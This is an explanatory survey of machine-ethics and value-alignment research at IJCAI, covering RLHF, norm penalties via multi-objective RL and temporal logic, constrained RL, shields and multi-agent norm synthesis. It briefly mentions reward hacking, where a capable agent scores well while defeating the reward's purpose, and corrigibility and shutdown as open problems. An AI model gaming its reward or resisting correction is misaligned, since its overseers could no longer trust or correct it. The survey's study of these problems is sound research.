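# Machine ethics and value alignment research at IJCAI

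## Ethics research at IJCAI and the ideas it uses

Machine ethics is research on building systems that take ethical considerations into account when they act. Value alignment is the related effort to make a system's behaviour agree with the values or intentions of the people it affects or serves. Researchers have published technical work on both for over two decades at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), which covers every branch of the field. Some have expressed social rules in logic and trained agents to follow them. Others have worked out who is to blame when many agents act together, or how an agent should behave when its stated objective is incomplete or wrong.

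IJCAI dates from 1969. Its thirty-fifth meeting took place in Bremen in August 2026, jointly with the European AI conference, ECAI. According to IJCAI's *Important Dates* page for that meeting, a main-track paper must report original, unpublished results in seven pages plus references, and the reviewers do not see the authors' names. IJCAI's *Call For Papers (Survey Track)* invites a structured synthesis of a well-established body of research, with "a personal stance on the topic", so a survey paper is better evidence of how its authors saw a field than of what the field as a whole believed. Survey submissions are not anonymous, because at least one author must send a CV as proof of expertise. According to DFKI (2026), the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, the 2026 meeting accepted 858 of 6,342 full submissions, or 13.53%. That figure includes the associated tracks and the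 demonstrations, so the main track's rate may differ.

### Where IJCAI files this work

Authors tag their papers with keywords. Two relevant ones are "Values", in the area AI Ethics, Trust, Fairness, and "Normative systems", in the area Agent-based and Multi-agent Systems. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) has both keywords, and the proceedings list it under a third area, Knowledge Representation and Reasoning.

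The printed contents therefore give an odd picture. IJCAI's *Proceedings of the Thirty-Fourth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) list 38 main-track papers under AI Ethics, Trust, Fairness. Sorting them by title alone, with each paper in one group, gives these numbers:

| Subject, judged by title | Papers |
|---|---|
| Fairness or bias | 12 |
| Explanation | 9 |
| Robustness or verification | 7 |
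| Privacy | 4 |
| Preference optimisation | 2 |
| Other (deepfake detection, for example) | 4 |
| Norms | 0 |

The sorting is rough, because a paper on verifying fairness could go in either of two rows, and a paper may deal with values without its title showing it. The two papers on preference optimisation, which trains a model on people's choices between outputs, come closest to value alignment. Even counting borderline papers, only a small share of the work here is about values and norms, though the area's name suggests them.

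Nearly all of the work on norms and responsibility appears outside the volume's ethics area. *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* and *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* are under multi-agent systems, and *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* is under knowledge representation. The special tracks include a few more papers, such as *Moral Compass*, a benchmark for ethical cognition, under AI and Social Good.

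None of IJCAI's five special tracks for 2026 is about alignment, whereas AAAI, the other large general AI conference, ran a special track on AI alignment in 2025. IJCAI's *Call For Papers And Projects (AI And Social Good)* does list ethics, fairness and bias mitigation among its themes, and VALE, a workshop on value engineering, came to the joint 2026 conference after three editions at ECAI.

### The basic terms, with a taxi as the example

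A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a decision problem using states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. For a driverless taxi at a red light at an empty junction, each state includes the taxi's position, the colour of the light and the positions of any other cars. The actions are to go or to wait. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, and the reward assigns a number to each combination of state and action. A policy is the rule the taxi uses to pick an action in each state.

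In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent finds a good policy by trial and error. "Good" has an exact meaning: the policy π should maximise the expected sum of rewards from the starting state s,

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ],  with s₀ = s.

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the taxi's reward is −1 for every ten seconds on the road, the light will stay red for another thirty seconds, and γ is 1, so nothing is discounted. Waiting then earns 3 points less than driving through. The reward includes no penalty for crossing an empty junction, so the optimal policy is to run the light.

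A norm is a rule, such as "stop on red", that obliges, forbids or permits behaviour and that an agent can break. A designer could put this norm into the reward as a penalty for running the light, which would have to exceed 3 points. A penalty of 4 would fail at the next junction if the light stayed red for a minute, because waiting would then lose 6 points. Norms also have more structure than a single penalty can represent. This one applies only when the light is red, and it has an exception for ambulances. It may also come with a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies once another norm has been broken. For example, a taxi that has entered on red should clear the junction quickly.

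A value is something people hold to be worth pursuing, and they can judge norms by it. Safety is the value behind the red-light rule. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Value-aligned AI*, treat the choice of norms as an alignment problem in its own right: which norms best fit the moral values and preferences of a society? At an empty junction the rule buys little safety and costs some time, so the answer can depend on the case. (The "value function" V above is only an expected total of rewards and has no moral content.)

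### Machine ethics, value alignment and safe RL

*Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (Vishwanath and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes machine ethics from AI alignment mainly by where each field finds its standard of good behaviour. Machine ethics researchers draw on moral philosophy to try to build agents that follow duties, weigh consequences or show virtues. They encode rules in advance ("top-down"), let the agent learn from its surroundings ("bottom-up"), or combine the two. Alignment researchers tend to avoid choosing a moral theory, because philosophers have not agreed on one. They look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept, and borrow from political philosophy and voting theory.

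An agent built on one ethical theory is open to every objection to that theory, while an agent built on consensus depends on whose views its designers collected and when, since values change. Vishwanath and Slavkovik conclude that neither machine ethics nor value alignment is closer to securing ethical behaviour. They also describe alignment as the more pessimistic school, a claim about temperament that is hard to test.

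In practice, machine ethics and value alignment overlap. Work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who used several rewards at once to make an agent behave civilly in a small game, has been cited as an implementation of ethical theory. The same group titled a 2022 paper on this approach *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*. For reading IJCAI papers, the label matters less than what standard the agent has to meet and who supplied it.

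In safe reinforcement learning (RL), the agent must also respect limits on harm or risk. An engineer states the limit, for instance a maximum probability of collision, so no moral theory or consensus is needed. Neufeld and colleagues explain that norms can't be treated as limits of this kind because they "define ideal rather than actual behaviour". A safety constraint rules out some behaviour, and a method succeeds if the agent avoids it. A norm still applies after the agent breaks it, and breaking it may create a new obligation. It may also give way to another norm. Because of these differences, Neufeld and colleagues adapted the restraining bolt, a safe-RL device that gives an agent extra rewards for satisfying logical formulas.

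### Two surveys from 2018

IJCAI's 2018 survey track included two reviews that have little in common, though both seem at first glance to be about making AI behave well.

*Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2018) reviewed work from the leading AI conferences and journals and divided it into four areas. The first is exploring ethical dilemmas. The main example is the Moral Machine, a website where 3 million participants chose whom a malfunctioning driverless car should spare. People generally preferred to save more lives, but many wanted someone else to own the cars that sacrifice their passengers.

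The second area, decision frameworks for individual agents, is the largest, with eight of the 20 works in the survey's table. One of these, Wu and Lin's "ethics shaping", learns from records of human behaviour, assuming that most of it is ethical. It adds a bonus to the agent's reward for ethical choices and subtracts a penalty for unethical ones. Another, MoralDM, combines comparison to earlier cases with fixed moral rules, some of which forbid an act whatever the consequences.

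The third area is collective decision frameworks. Noothigattu and colleagues used the Moral Machine data to learn a model of each voter's preferences, then combined the models into one that can choose an outcome in a new dilemma. Yu and colleagues warn that people's answers in such surveys often differ from what they do, and a voting system built on those answers has the same weakness.

The fourth area is ethics in human-AI interaction, which covers systems designed to influence people, such as an app that nudges its user to exercise. Here the survey starts from the Belmont Report, a set of principles for research on human subjects. Applied to such an app, the principles require, among other things, that it respect the user's autonomy and do more good than harm.

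*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), by Tom Everitt, Gary Lea and Marcus Hutter, covers research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a human's. It includes forecasts of when AGI might arrive, views of what would follow, and public policy on it. The core of the review is a list of problems, including value specification (giving a system the right goals), corrigibility (building a system that lets people correct it or shut it down), reliability, security against attackers, safe learning and intelligibility. The off-switch game, a small mathematical model of the shutdown decision, belongs to this literature.

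Yu and colleagues call public anxiety about AI mostly an overreaction, judge AGI to be decades away, and focus on existing systems such as driverless cars. The two groups also differ on rewards. Wu and Lin treat the reward as a convenient place to put ethics, while AGI safety researchers see it as a source of danger, because a capable agent may score well while defeating the reward's purpose. Neither survey covers much of the other community's central problem.

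### What each tradition takes as given

Behind these differences are three research traditions, and the taxi shows how they diverge.

Researchers in knowledge representation, the branch of AI that encodes facts and rules in formal languages, start with explicit rules such as "stop on red, unless you are an ambulance". They state each rule precisely, settle its conflicts with other rules, and derive what the taxi should do. Because the rules are explicit, Neufeld and colleagues can prove that their optimal policies minimize norm violations, given a ranking of the norms. The proof does not establish that the norms are the right ones. Somebody has to write them, and Vishwanath and Slavkovik object that rules fixed in advance cannot account for every situation.

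Multi-agent researchers begin with a society. Alechina, Logan and Perelli (2025), in *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms*, also use a junction, where two agents crash if both go at once. At each step their norm forbids one agent to move, alternating between the two like a traffic light. The designer states a goal for the whole system and computes a norm that achieves it, preferably one that places little burden on those who enforce it and those who obey it. A smoking ban, for example, places a considerable burden on smokers but none on non-smokers. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, define equilibrium as the state in which members' values and the governing norms align, and they expect it to break down as people join and leave the society. Virginia Dignum's 2017 IJCAI paper, "Responsible Autonomy", likewise places responsibility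 in the wider social system around a machine.

Machine-learning researchers begin with data or feedback. They would record thousands of human drivers, or show passengers two trips and ask which was better, and then fit the taxi's behaviour to the data. This approach doesn't need a written rule, which is a great advantage when nobody can write one. But if most drivers roll through red lights at night, the taxi will learn to do so too, and there will be no written norm to check it against. Most alignment work at machine-learning conferences takes this approach.

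### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the tradition's best-known method. Xinpeng Wang, Shitong Duan and colleagues reviewed it in *On the Essence and Prospect: An Investigation of Alignment Approaches for Big Models* (IJCAI 2024), which sorts alignment methods for large models into reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning and in-context learning. RLHF belongs to the first group. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model directly on examples of good answers, and in-context learning puts instructions or examples into the prompt without changing the model.

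RLHF usually starts from a language model that has already had some supervised fine-tuning. People see two of its answers, a and b, to the same prompt x and choose the better one. Engineers then train a second model, the reward model r, to predict these choices. The standard formula is

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, a) − r(x, b)])).

If answer a scores one point more than answer b, the formula predicts that people will choose a about 73% of the time. In the last stage, the language model becomes the policy in an RL problem where the state is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. Training maximises the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point. The reward model is only an estimate, so without this penalty the language model could learn to give strange answers that score highly but that no one would like.

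Vishwanath and Slavkovik describe RLHF as a way of collecting an "overlapping consensus", a term from the philosopher John Rawls. This seems too generous. Rawls meant principles that people with different world views can each endorse for their own reasons, and fitting a reward model to pooled choices doesn't identify such principles. If 60% of raters prefer one answer and 40% the other, the model gives the first a slightly higher score, but the score doesn't reflect either side's reasons. Wang, Duan and colleagues stress two practical difficulties with RLHF: the data is expensive, and it is hard to supervise a model on tasks that people struggle to judge.

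Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, lets them train the language model directly on the choices. It works because, for the best policy under the objective above, the reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of an answer, plus a term that cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. The two preference-optimisation papers in IJCAI's 2025 ethics area belong to this wider line of work.

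For tasks with checkable answers, developers have also replaced human judgement with programs. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1-Zero model in 2025 with rewards from fixed rules, such as checking whether a mathematical answer was correct. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model partly because the language model might learn to exploit one. Fixed rules work for mathematics and code, but offer little help in judging whether a reply is kind.

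In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, from the 2025 track on human-centred AI, Carter Blair, Kate Larson and Edith Law respond to the pooling of raters by building a separate reward model for each person. They build each model through a conversation in which that person works out what they prefer.

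## Enforcing written norms on a learning agent

Suppose a delivery robot can earn a reward of 8 by taking a shortcut through a park closed to robots, or 5 by keeping to the road. To enforce the ban, its designer subtracts a penalty w from the reward for each violation. The shortcut is then worth 8 − w, so the robot keeps to the road only if w is more than 3.

A person can work out the penalties by hand when there are only two routes, but a realistic agent has far too many policies to compare that way. When norms conflict, the penalty for one also affects whether the agent obeys another. Several IJCAI papers therefore compute the penalties.

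### The smallest ethical weight

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) uses multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), in which an agent has several separate rewards. R₀ measures success at the agent's own task. R_N is negative when the agent breaks a norm, and R_E is positive when it does something praiseworthy. The paper defines a policy as ethical if no other policy does better on either R_N or R_E, so an agent can't make up for violations with good deeds. An ethical-optimal policy earns the most on R₀ among the ethical ones.

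The agent itself learns from a single combined reward,

R₀ + w(R_N + R_E),

and the task is to find a weight w for which every optimal policy is ethical-optimal. They prove that one exists whenever there is at least one ethical policy. Take any unethical policy that is optimal at some w. An ethical policy beats it on the ethical rewards, so a large enough increase in w makes the unethical policy worse overall. The designer can then use a weight high enough to defeat the most tempting unethical policy.

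They summarise the condition as "ought implies can", but it is stronger than that because it requires a single policy to be the best at both keeping norms and earning praise. If the most praiseworthy act requires breaking a norm, there is no ethical policy and the theorem doesn't apply.

To find w, their algorithm first computes the policies that are optimal for at least one weight, which form part of what is known as the convex hull. It then picks out the ethical-optimal ones and solves for the values of w at which they beat the rest. The test case was a small game in which garbage blocks an agent's way. Reaching the goal earns 20 and every other step costs 1. Throwing the garbage at another agent costs 10 on R_N, and pushing it into a bin earns 10 on R_E. Three policies are optimal for some weight:

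| Policy | Own task | Norm | Praise | Optimal when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Only avoid hitting the other agent | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Take the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

Solving 0.59 + 2.4w = 2.27 gives the last threshold, w = 0.7. With a weight just above that, an agent learned to use the bin through Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. The guarantee depends on ethical rewards that a person wrote by hand.

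*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), a later journal paper, extends the approach to several ranked values. The agent balanced safety, comfort and its own achievement, and behaved differently depending on how the researchers ranked the three.

### Describing violations in logic

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan replace the handwritten ethical reward with logical formulas in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, a distinguished paper at IJCAI 2025. They write the formulas in linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf), a language for describing finite sequences of events. LTLf adds operators for time to the usual "and" (∧) and "not" (¬). For example, ◇p means p is true at some point, and p U q means p stays true until q is true.

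Each formula describes how an agent breaks a norm. For "stop on red" it is ◇(red ∧ ¬stop): at some point the light is red and the taxi doesn't stop. Norms with deadlines take a little more. A merchant who must get from home to the market before sunset breaks the norm if

◇(at_home ∧ (¬at_market U sundown)),

meaning that at some point he is at home and then doesn't reach the market before the sun goes down.

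Software turns the formula into an automaton, a machine that moves between a few states as events occur. The market automaton starts in a waiting state and moves to a second state when the merchant is at home. It returns to waiting if he reaches the market, and enters a final state if the sun sets first. Entering the final state triggers the penalty, and the automaton then resets so it can detect another violation. The agent's state includes the state of every automaton, so its policy can depend on whether a visit to the market is still due.

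De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the restraining bolt in 2019, naming it after the device that keeps droids obedient in Star Wars. The original version rewarded compliance, which causes trouble with conditional norms. A taxi complies with "stop on red" whenever the light isn't red, so it can collect more reward by driving around indefinitely than by finishing its trip. Penalising violations instead removes this incentive, because the taxi gets no reward while the norm doesn't apply.

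### Ranking the norms and finding the penalties

The agent now has a reward for its task and a separate reward for each norm, equal to −1 at each violation. Sometimes a single policy is best for every norm. The paper's first theorem is that such a policy minimises the expected discounted number of violations of each norm, and its second is that such a policy exists if every state has an action that is best for all the norms.

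Because violations are discounted, an agent can satisfy the theorem while breaking a norm more often, provided it does so later. With a discount factor of 0.9, a violation ten steps away counts as about 0.35, so two violations at that distance count for less than one now.

When norms conflict, no policy is best for all of them, so the designer has to rank them. The ranking is lexicographic, meaning that the agent first considers only the policies that are best on the top norm, then chooses among those by the second norm, and so on, with the task reward last. The third theorem is that a policy respecting the ranking always exists. The fourth is that every policy that is optimal for the combined reward respects the ranking if the penalties come from the procedure below.

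The procedure starts with convex hull value iteration. Ordinary value iteration computes the best achievable total reward in each state by repeatedly updating it from the values of the states that can follow. The convex hull version keeps a set of value vectors for each state, covering every policy that is optimal for some choice of penalties. Each vector lists how the policy does on each norm and on the task. The program picks the vector V* that is best by the ranking, and a linear program finds the smallest penalties r₁, …, r_N that make it win:

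minimise r₁ + … + r_N
subject to w · V*(s) ≥ w · V(s) + ε for every rival policy and state s, with every rᵢ > 0.

Here w = (r₁, …, r_N, 1), where the final 1 is the weight on the task, and ε is a small margin. The robot example has one norm and one rival, and the program would return a penalty just above 3.

### The travelling merchant

The three test cases take place on a small map where a merchant gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market on the far side. Bandits attack in dangerous areas. The merchant can then fight, give up his goods or try to flee, which always fails.

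In the first case, his top norm is to reach the market before sunset and his second is to stay out of dangerous areas. Every route to the market crosses a dangerous area, so with the second norm alone he circles near home until time runs out. With both norms, he crosses one dangerous area to reach the market and avoids another, even though crossing it would bring him more resources. The computed penalties are 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the higher-ranked norm has the smaller penalty.

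This follows from the linear program, though it looks like a mistake. In a simplified version with made-up rewards, staying at home earns 0, crossing one dangerous area earns 50 and crossing two earns 100. Let m be the penalty for missing the market and d the penalty for each dangerous area. The ranking requires exactly one crossing. One crossing beats two if 50 − d > 100 − 2d, so d must be more than 50. It beats staying at home if 50 − d > −m, so m must be more than d − 50. With d = 51, any m above 1 is enough. The penalty for missing the market can be small because the merchant already has a good reason to go, while the penalty for danger has to outweigh the profit from a second crossing.

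The penalties therefore don't measure how much each norm matters, and they may stop working if the task changes. Suppose m is 2 and the rewards for one and two crossings fall to 10 and 60. One crossing is now worth 10 − 51 = −41 and staying at home is worth −2, so the merchant stays at home and breaks his top norm. The designer would have to recompute the penalties.

The second case adds a contrary-to-duty obligation, which requires the merchant to give up his goods if he enters a dangerous area and bandits attack. The experimenters forced him to keep moving toward the market, and he gave up his goods in the first dangerous area and avoided the second. The penalty is 67.7 for failing to give up the goods and 2.9 for entering a dangerous area, down from 57.5 in the first case. The penalty for entering is probably lower because entering now means losing the goods, which is itself a strong deterrent.

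The third case forbids cutting wood, but after 15 time steps a merchant with none may cut some. The ban's penalty and the permission's reward are both 88.1, so they cancel when both norms apply. The merchant passes the first tree, cuts wood at the second once the permission applies, and then obeys the ban again. Because the agent learns a separate value estimate for each norm, the designer can switch a norm on or off without retraining, at most rerunning the linear program.

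Finding the two penalties in the first case took about 2.5 hours on one processor core with up to 256 GB of memory, which is a lot for two norms on a small map. The number of policies in the convex hull can grow exponentially with the number of states, and each norm multiplies the number of states by the size of its automaton. The penalties for the other two cases were much easier to compute.

### When a strict ranking is too strict

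In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, from the knowledge-representation conference KR, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) raise a more basic problem with lexicographic ranking. If a driverless car's top norm is to avoid collisions, the car will never leave the garage, where the chance of a collision is zero, because no amount of success on lower norms or on the task can make up for even a tiny risk on the road.

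Their remedy is to score policies with a softer formula,

score = (average task reward ÷ maximum) + Σᵢ b^(rank of norm i) × (compliance with norm i),

where compliance is 1 if the agent never breaks the norm and falls toward 0 as violations increase. More important norms have higher rank numbers, and two norms can share a rank. A very large b brings back the strict ranking. With b = 10, the value in their main experiments, a one-point drop in compliance with a norm is worth accepting for a gain of more than ten points on the norm just below it.

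Someone still has to choose b, and the choice has moral consequences. Suppose the car's only norm is to avoid collisions, and that norm has rank 1. A trip earns the maximum reward, and staying in the garage earns nothing. With b = 10, the car would accept a collision risk of almost 10% for a single trip. That may be acceptable in a game, but a real car would need a vastly larger b.

Since computing the convex hull takes too much computation for large problems, they search for penalties by trial and error. An optimiser proposes a set of penalties, trains agents with them, scores the results and tries again. They tested this in a version of Pac-Man with two ghosts, using DQN and PPO, two standard neural-network algorithms. One norm forbids eating ghosts. Another, which takes priority when both apply, requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before his score reaches 100. A contrary-to-duty obligation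 requires him to pause for a turn after eating one.

| Norms | Algorithm | Violations per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | PPO | – | 85% | 1,498 |
| No ghosts | DQN | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Eat one early | PPO | 0.056 | 83% | 1,441 |
| Eat one early; no ghosts | PPO | 0.036; 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| Eat one early; no ghosts | DQN | 0.41; 0.09 | 18% | 44 |
| Eat one early; no ghosts; pause | PPO | 0.033; 1.10; 0.003 | 90% | 1,030 |

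When the first two norms conflict, Pac-Man must eat one ghost per game to obey the higher-priority one, so PPO's 1.03 violations of the ban are close to the minimum. DQN did badly on the same task. When the agents learned from screen images, training on the conflicting norms failed, apparently because the penalty for not eating a ghost comes long after the missed chance.

The experiments also support the objection to strict ranking. In a version that permits eating the blue ghost, raising b barely improved compliance with the top norm and greatly increased violations of the lower one. Under the plain ban, the method produced far fewer violations than two rival methods that use planning to correct the agent's actions (at most 0.009 per game, against 0.06 and 0.19). With the blue-ghost exception, the three methods performed about equally well.

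No theorem supports the softer method, and it takes a lot of computation. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler ran 100 trials for each set of norms and trained five agents per trial. The longest training runs took roughly five hours per agent, which would add up to about 2,500 hours on a single core for one set of norms.

### Whether the behaviour is moral

An agent that avoids penalties may do so only because this increases its reward. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, ask when it makes sense to call such behaviour moral. They argue that morality needs a separate reward function from the agent's task, because what is best for the agent can be morally wrong. The most moral policy is then the one that maximises the moral reward, and individual actions count as moral because they belong to that policy.

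Both IJCAI papers above meet the first requirement, since they keep ethical rewards separate from the task reward. Knoks and Slavkovik also object that a single number can represent only one respect in which an action is good or bad, whereas people usually have several different reasons for and against what they do. Separate rewards for each norm partly answer this objection, because a designer can see which norm an action breaks. But the combined reward that the agent maximises is no guide to morality, because its penalty for entering a dangerous area fell from 57.5 to 2.9 between two of the merchant cases even though doing so had not become more acceptable.

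Their criterion concerns an agent's structure and doesn't settle whether its moral reward is right. One of their examples is a 2016 thought experiment by Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, in which an agent doesn't know whether the ethical thing is to bake people a cake or kill them. In one possible state, killing three people earns a reward of 3, so killing them would be the moral choice under the criterion.

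### Limits on cost

In constrained reinforcement learning, a form of safe RL, the agent maximises its reward while some separately measured cost stays within a limit. *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2021), from IJCAI's survey track, divides the limits into two types. A cumulative constraint applies to a total or average, such as the energy a robot uses on a trip:

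maximise E[ΣγᵗR] subject to E[ΣγᵗC] ≤ d.

An instantaneous constraint must hold at every step. For example, a car must never take an action that could cause an accident. Zhao and colleagues reviewed work on these constraints in a 2023 IJCAI survey, under the name "state-wise" safety.

A cumulative limit leads to different behaviour from a norm. Suppose the delivery robot may enter the park on 10% of its trips on average. The best policy uses the whole allowance and earns 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.3 per trip. Lagrangian relaxation, the most common way to find such a policy, also uses a penalty, but raises it while the rate of park entries is above the limit and lowers it when the rate is below. Here the penalty would settle at 3, the break-even point from the start of this section.

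According to the survey, the method is sensitive to its initial settings, and agents often exceed the limit during training. An alternative, interior-point policy optimisation, adds a penalty that is close to zero while the agent is well within the limit and grows without bound as the agent approaches the limit. Any agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment will break some limits while it learns.

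Constraints offer a simple answer to the garage problem, since an engineer can set an acceptable collision risk and let the car drive. But a limit on time spent in dangerous areas doesn't specify what the merchant should do when bandits attack.

### Shields

A shield intervenes before the agent acts. A traditional shield rejects any action that a safety model classifies as unsafe and makes the agent choose again. The model must therefore classify each action as safe or unsafe, even when sensor readings are uncertain. This kind of shield can also distort learning, because the algorithm updates the original policy as if the agent had chosen its actions without the shield.

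Yang, Marra and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023), adjust the probabilities of the actions instead. If π(a|s) is the probability that the agent picks action a in state s, the shielded probability is

π⁺(a|s) = π(a|s) × P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s).

The denominator is the average safety of the original policy, so actions that are safer than average become more likely. In the paper's example, a car's sensors give an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, and accelerating into an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. If we assume for simplicity that the car would otherwise accelerate half the time and brake half the time, and that braking is always safe, average safety is 0.64. The shield then cuts the chance of accelerating from 50% to 0.5 × 0.28 / 0.64, or about 22%, and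 raises the overall chance of staying safe from 64% to 84%.

The shielded policy is provably never less safe than the original, as judged by the safety model. It can still be dangerous, as the remaining 16% shows, so training also includes a separate penalty for unsafe policies. The shield's formula is differentiable, so the learning algorithm can account for the shield's effect when it updates the policy.

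Yang and colleagues tested the method in two grid games and a car-racing game. With noisy sensors, their agents committed 51.3% fewer violations than unshielded PPO and 24.5% fewer than agents with a traditional shield, and earned slightly more reward. In car racing, the traditional shield led to 18% more violations than using no shield, even with perfect sensors. The sensors didn't account for the car's momentum, and an agent that relied on them entirely couldn't learn to allow for it.

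Looking further ahead made the agents safer. In the Pac-Man game, the normalised violation score fell from 0.82 with one step of look-ahead to 0.57 with three. But the logical circuit behind the shield grew from 116 elements to 8,246. At four steps it had 373,676 elements and took 27 seconds to evaluate. This growth is a serious obstacle for norms with deadlines. Three steps may be enough to avoid a nearby ghost, but getting the merchant to market by sunset would require looking ahead over most of his journey.

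## Rules and responsibility among many agents

The merchant's designer already had a list of norms, and only one agent could break them. When there are many agents, someone has to work out which rules are needed, because two cars that each drive sensibly can still collide. Someone also has to decide who is responsible for a collision. Multi-agent researchers have tried to compute answers to both questions.

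### Computing the cheapest norm

*Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* models a group as a game. In each state of the world, every agent picks an action, and the combination of actions determines the next state. A norm is a small state machine attached to this game that lists, at each step, the actions that are illegal for each agent. Doing nothing is always legal. The norm is dynamic because its internal states let it take the past into account. For example, it can forbid a car to go now because that car went last time, whereas a static norm can depend only on the current situation.

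At the paper's two-car junction, the goal is that agent 1 can keep crossing back and forth without a crash, whatever agent 2 does. Agent 1 can't guarantee this alone, but it can under the alternating norm. The designer writes such goals in a logic that can express what agents can bring about and that a Nash equilibrium exists, meaning a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy.

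The designer then assigns each prohibition a cost to represent its burden. Suppose agent 1 is an ambulance, and stopping it costs 100 while stopping the other car costs 1. The alternating norm has a maximum cost of 100 in a single step and an average cost of 50.5. A norm that stops the other car at every step has a maximum cost of 1, and it still meets the goal because the goal covers only the ambulance. No norm that works has a lower maximum, so the method could well return one under which the other car never moves. A designer who wants both cars to cross has to include that in the goal.

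The better measure of cost depends on the case. For example, a short lockdown in a pandemic has a high maximum cost but a low average cost.

Alechina, Logan and Perelli find a norm whose maximum cost is at most m by adding an imaginary player whose moves are sets of prohibitions. A norm is then a strategy for this player, and a suitable norm exists if the player has a strategy that achieves the goal. They impose the cost limit by removing every move that costs more than m. This leads to their main result, that finding a norm within a cost limit has the same complexity as finding one without a limit.

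That complexity is very high. If the goal begins with "there is a strategy" and switches h times between "there is" and "for every", a tower of h + 1 exponentials bounds the running time. With h = 1, the running time can grow like 2 to the power of 2 to the power of a polynomial. If the goal begins with "for every", the tower has one more level.

Average cost causes a different problem, because a lowest-cost norm may not exist. If the ambulance has to keep crossing but can wait any length of time in between, a norm can stop the other car once every n steps, at an average cost of 1/n. The norm needs n internal states to count to n. A larger n always lowers the cost, but no finite norm reduces it to zero. The paper proves that, for a restricted class of goals, some finite norm always comes within any chosen margin of the best possible cost.

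Agents cannot break these norms because the system makes illegal actions impossible. This removes the difference between norms and safety constraints, which is that norms can be broken. The paper leaves fines and other sanctions to future work.

### Norms that emerge from explanations

Many norms emerge without a designer, as when people learn to silence their phones in meetings because others scowl when one rings. But a scowl conveys little information, and someone who answers a call may have a good excuse, such as a sick parent. *Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2018) tests what happens when agents that break a norm give their reasons.

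Each simulated agent decides whether to answer its user's phone. The starting norms are to answer at home, at parties and in the emergency room, and to ignore calls in libraries and meetings. Other norms are to answer family, friends and coworkers, but to answer strangers only if the call is urgent. The norms can conflict, for example when a relative calls during a meeting.

The experiment compared three kinds of agent. Fixed agents follow the starting norms, choose at random when norms conflict, and punish every deviation. Sanctioning agents learn from the punishments they receive, but still punish others according to the starting norms. Poros agents disclose their context. When one answers a call, it tells the people nearby who called and how urgent it was, and tells the caller where it is and who is around. The others then approve or disapprove based on what they would have done in that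 situation.

The simulations ran for 3,000 steps with 250 or 1,000 agents. "Experience" combines the payoffs of everyone affected by a call, and "cohesion" is the proportion of agents that see the actions around them as complying with the norms. These are the results for 250 agents in a densely connected network:

| Society | Agents | Experience | Cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic (weighs everyone equally) | Fixed | 0.53 | 52.1% |
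| Pragmatic | Sanctioning | 1.11 | 61.2% |
| Pragmatic | Poros | 2.14 | 82.0% |
| Considerate (favours the people nearby) | Sanctioning | −0.33 | 41.3% |
| Considerate | Poros | −0.14 | 48.4% |
| Selfish | Sanctioning | 1.22 | 63.5% |
| Selfish | Poros | 2.13 | 82.0% |

The considerate society did worst, because its agents ignored calls they should have answered. The pragmatic results barely changed with 1,000 agents.

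Part of the advantage of disclosure comes from the scoring. In the other two groups, a bystander loses 1 point whenever someone answers a phone in a meeting, but a bystander among Poros agents gains 1 point if it agrees that the call was worth answering. The simulation therefore assumes that a good excuse turns annoyance into satisfaction, which seems optimistic. The agents also disclose their context every time and never lie. A real user might not want a whole meeting to know that his father is ill, and Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge the threat to privacy.

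Norms that emerge among agents can also be unfair. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) warn that these norms can subjugate some agents when agents ignore their effect on others. Their agents apply maximin, a principle from Rawls that favours the outcome in which the worst-off are as well off as possible. In simulated harvesting, societies of these agents had higher welfare and a better minimum experience than societies without the principle.

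### Degrees of responsibility and blame

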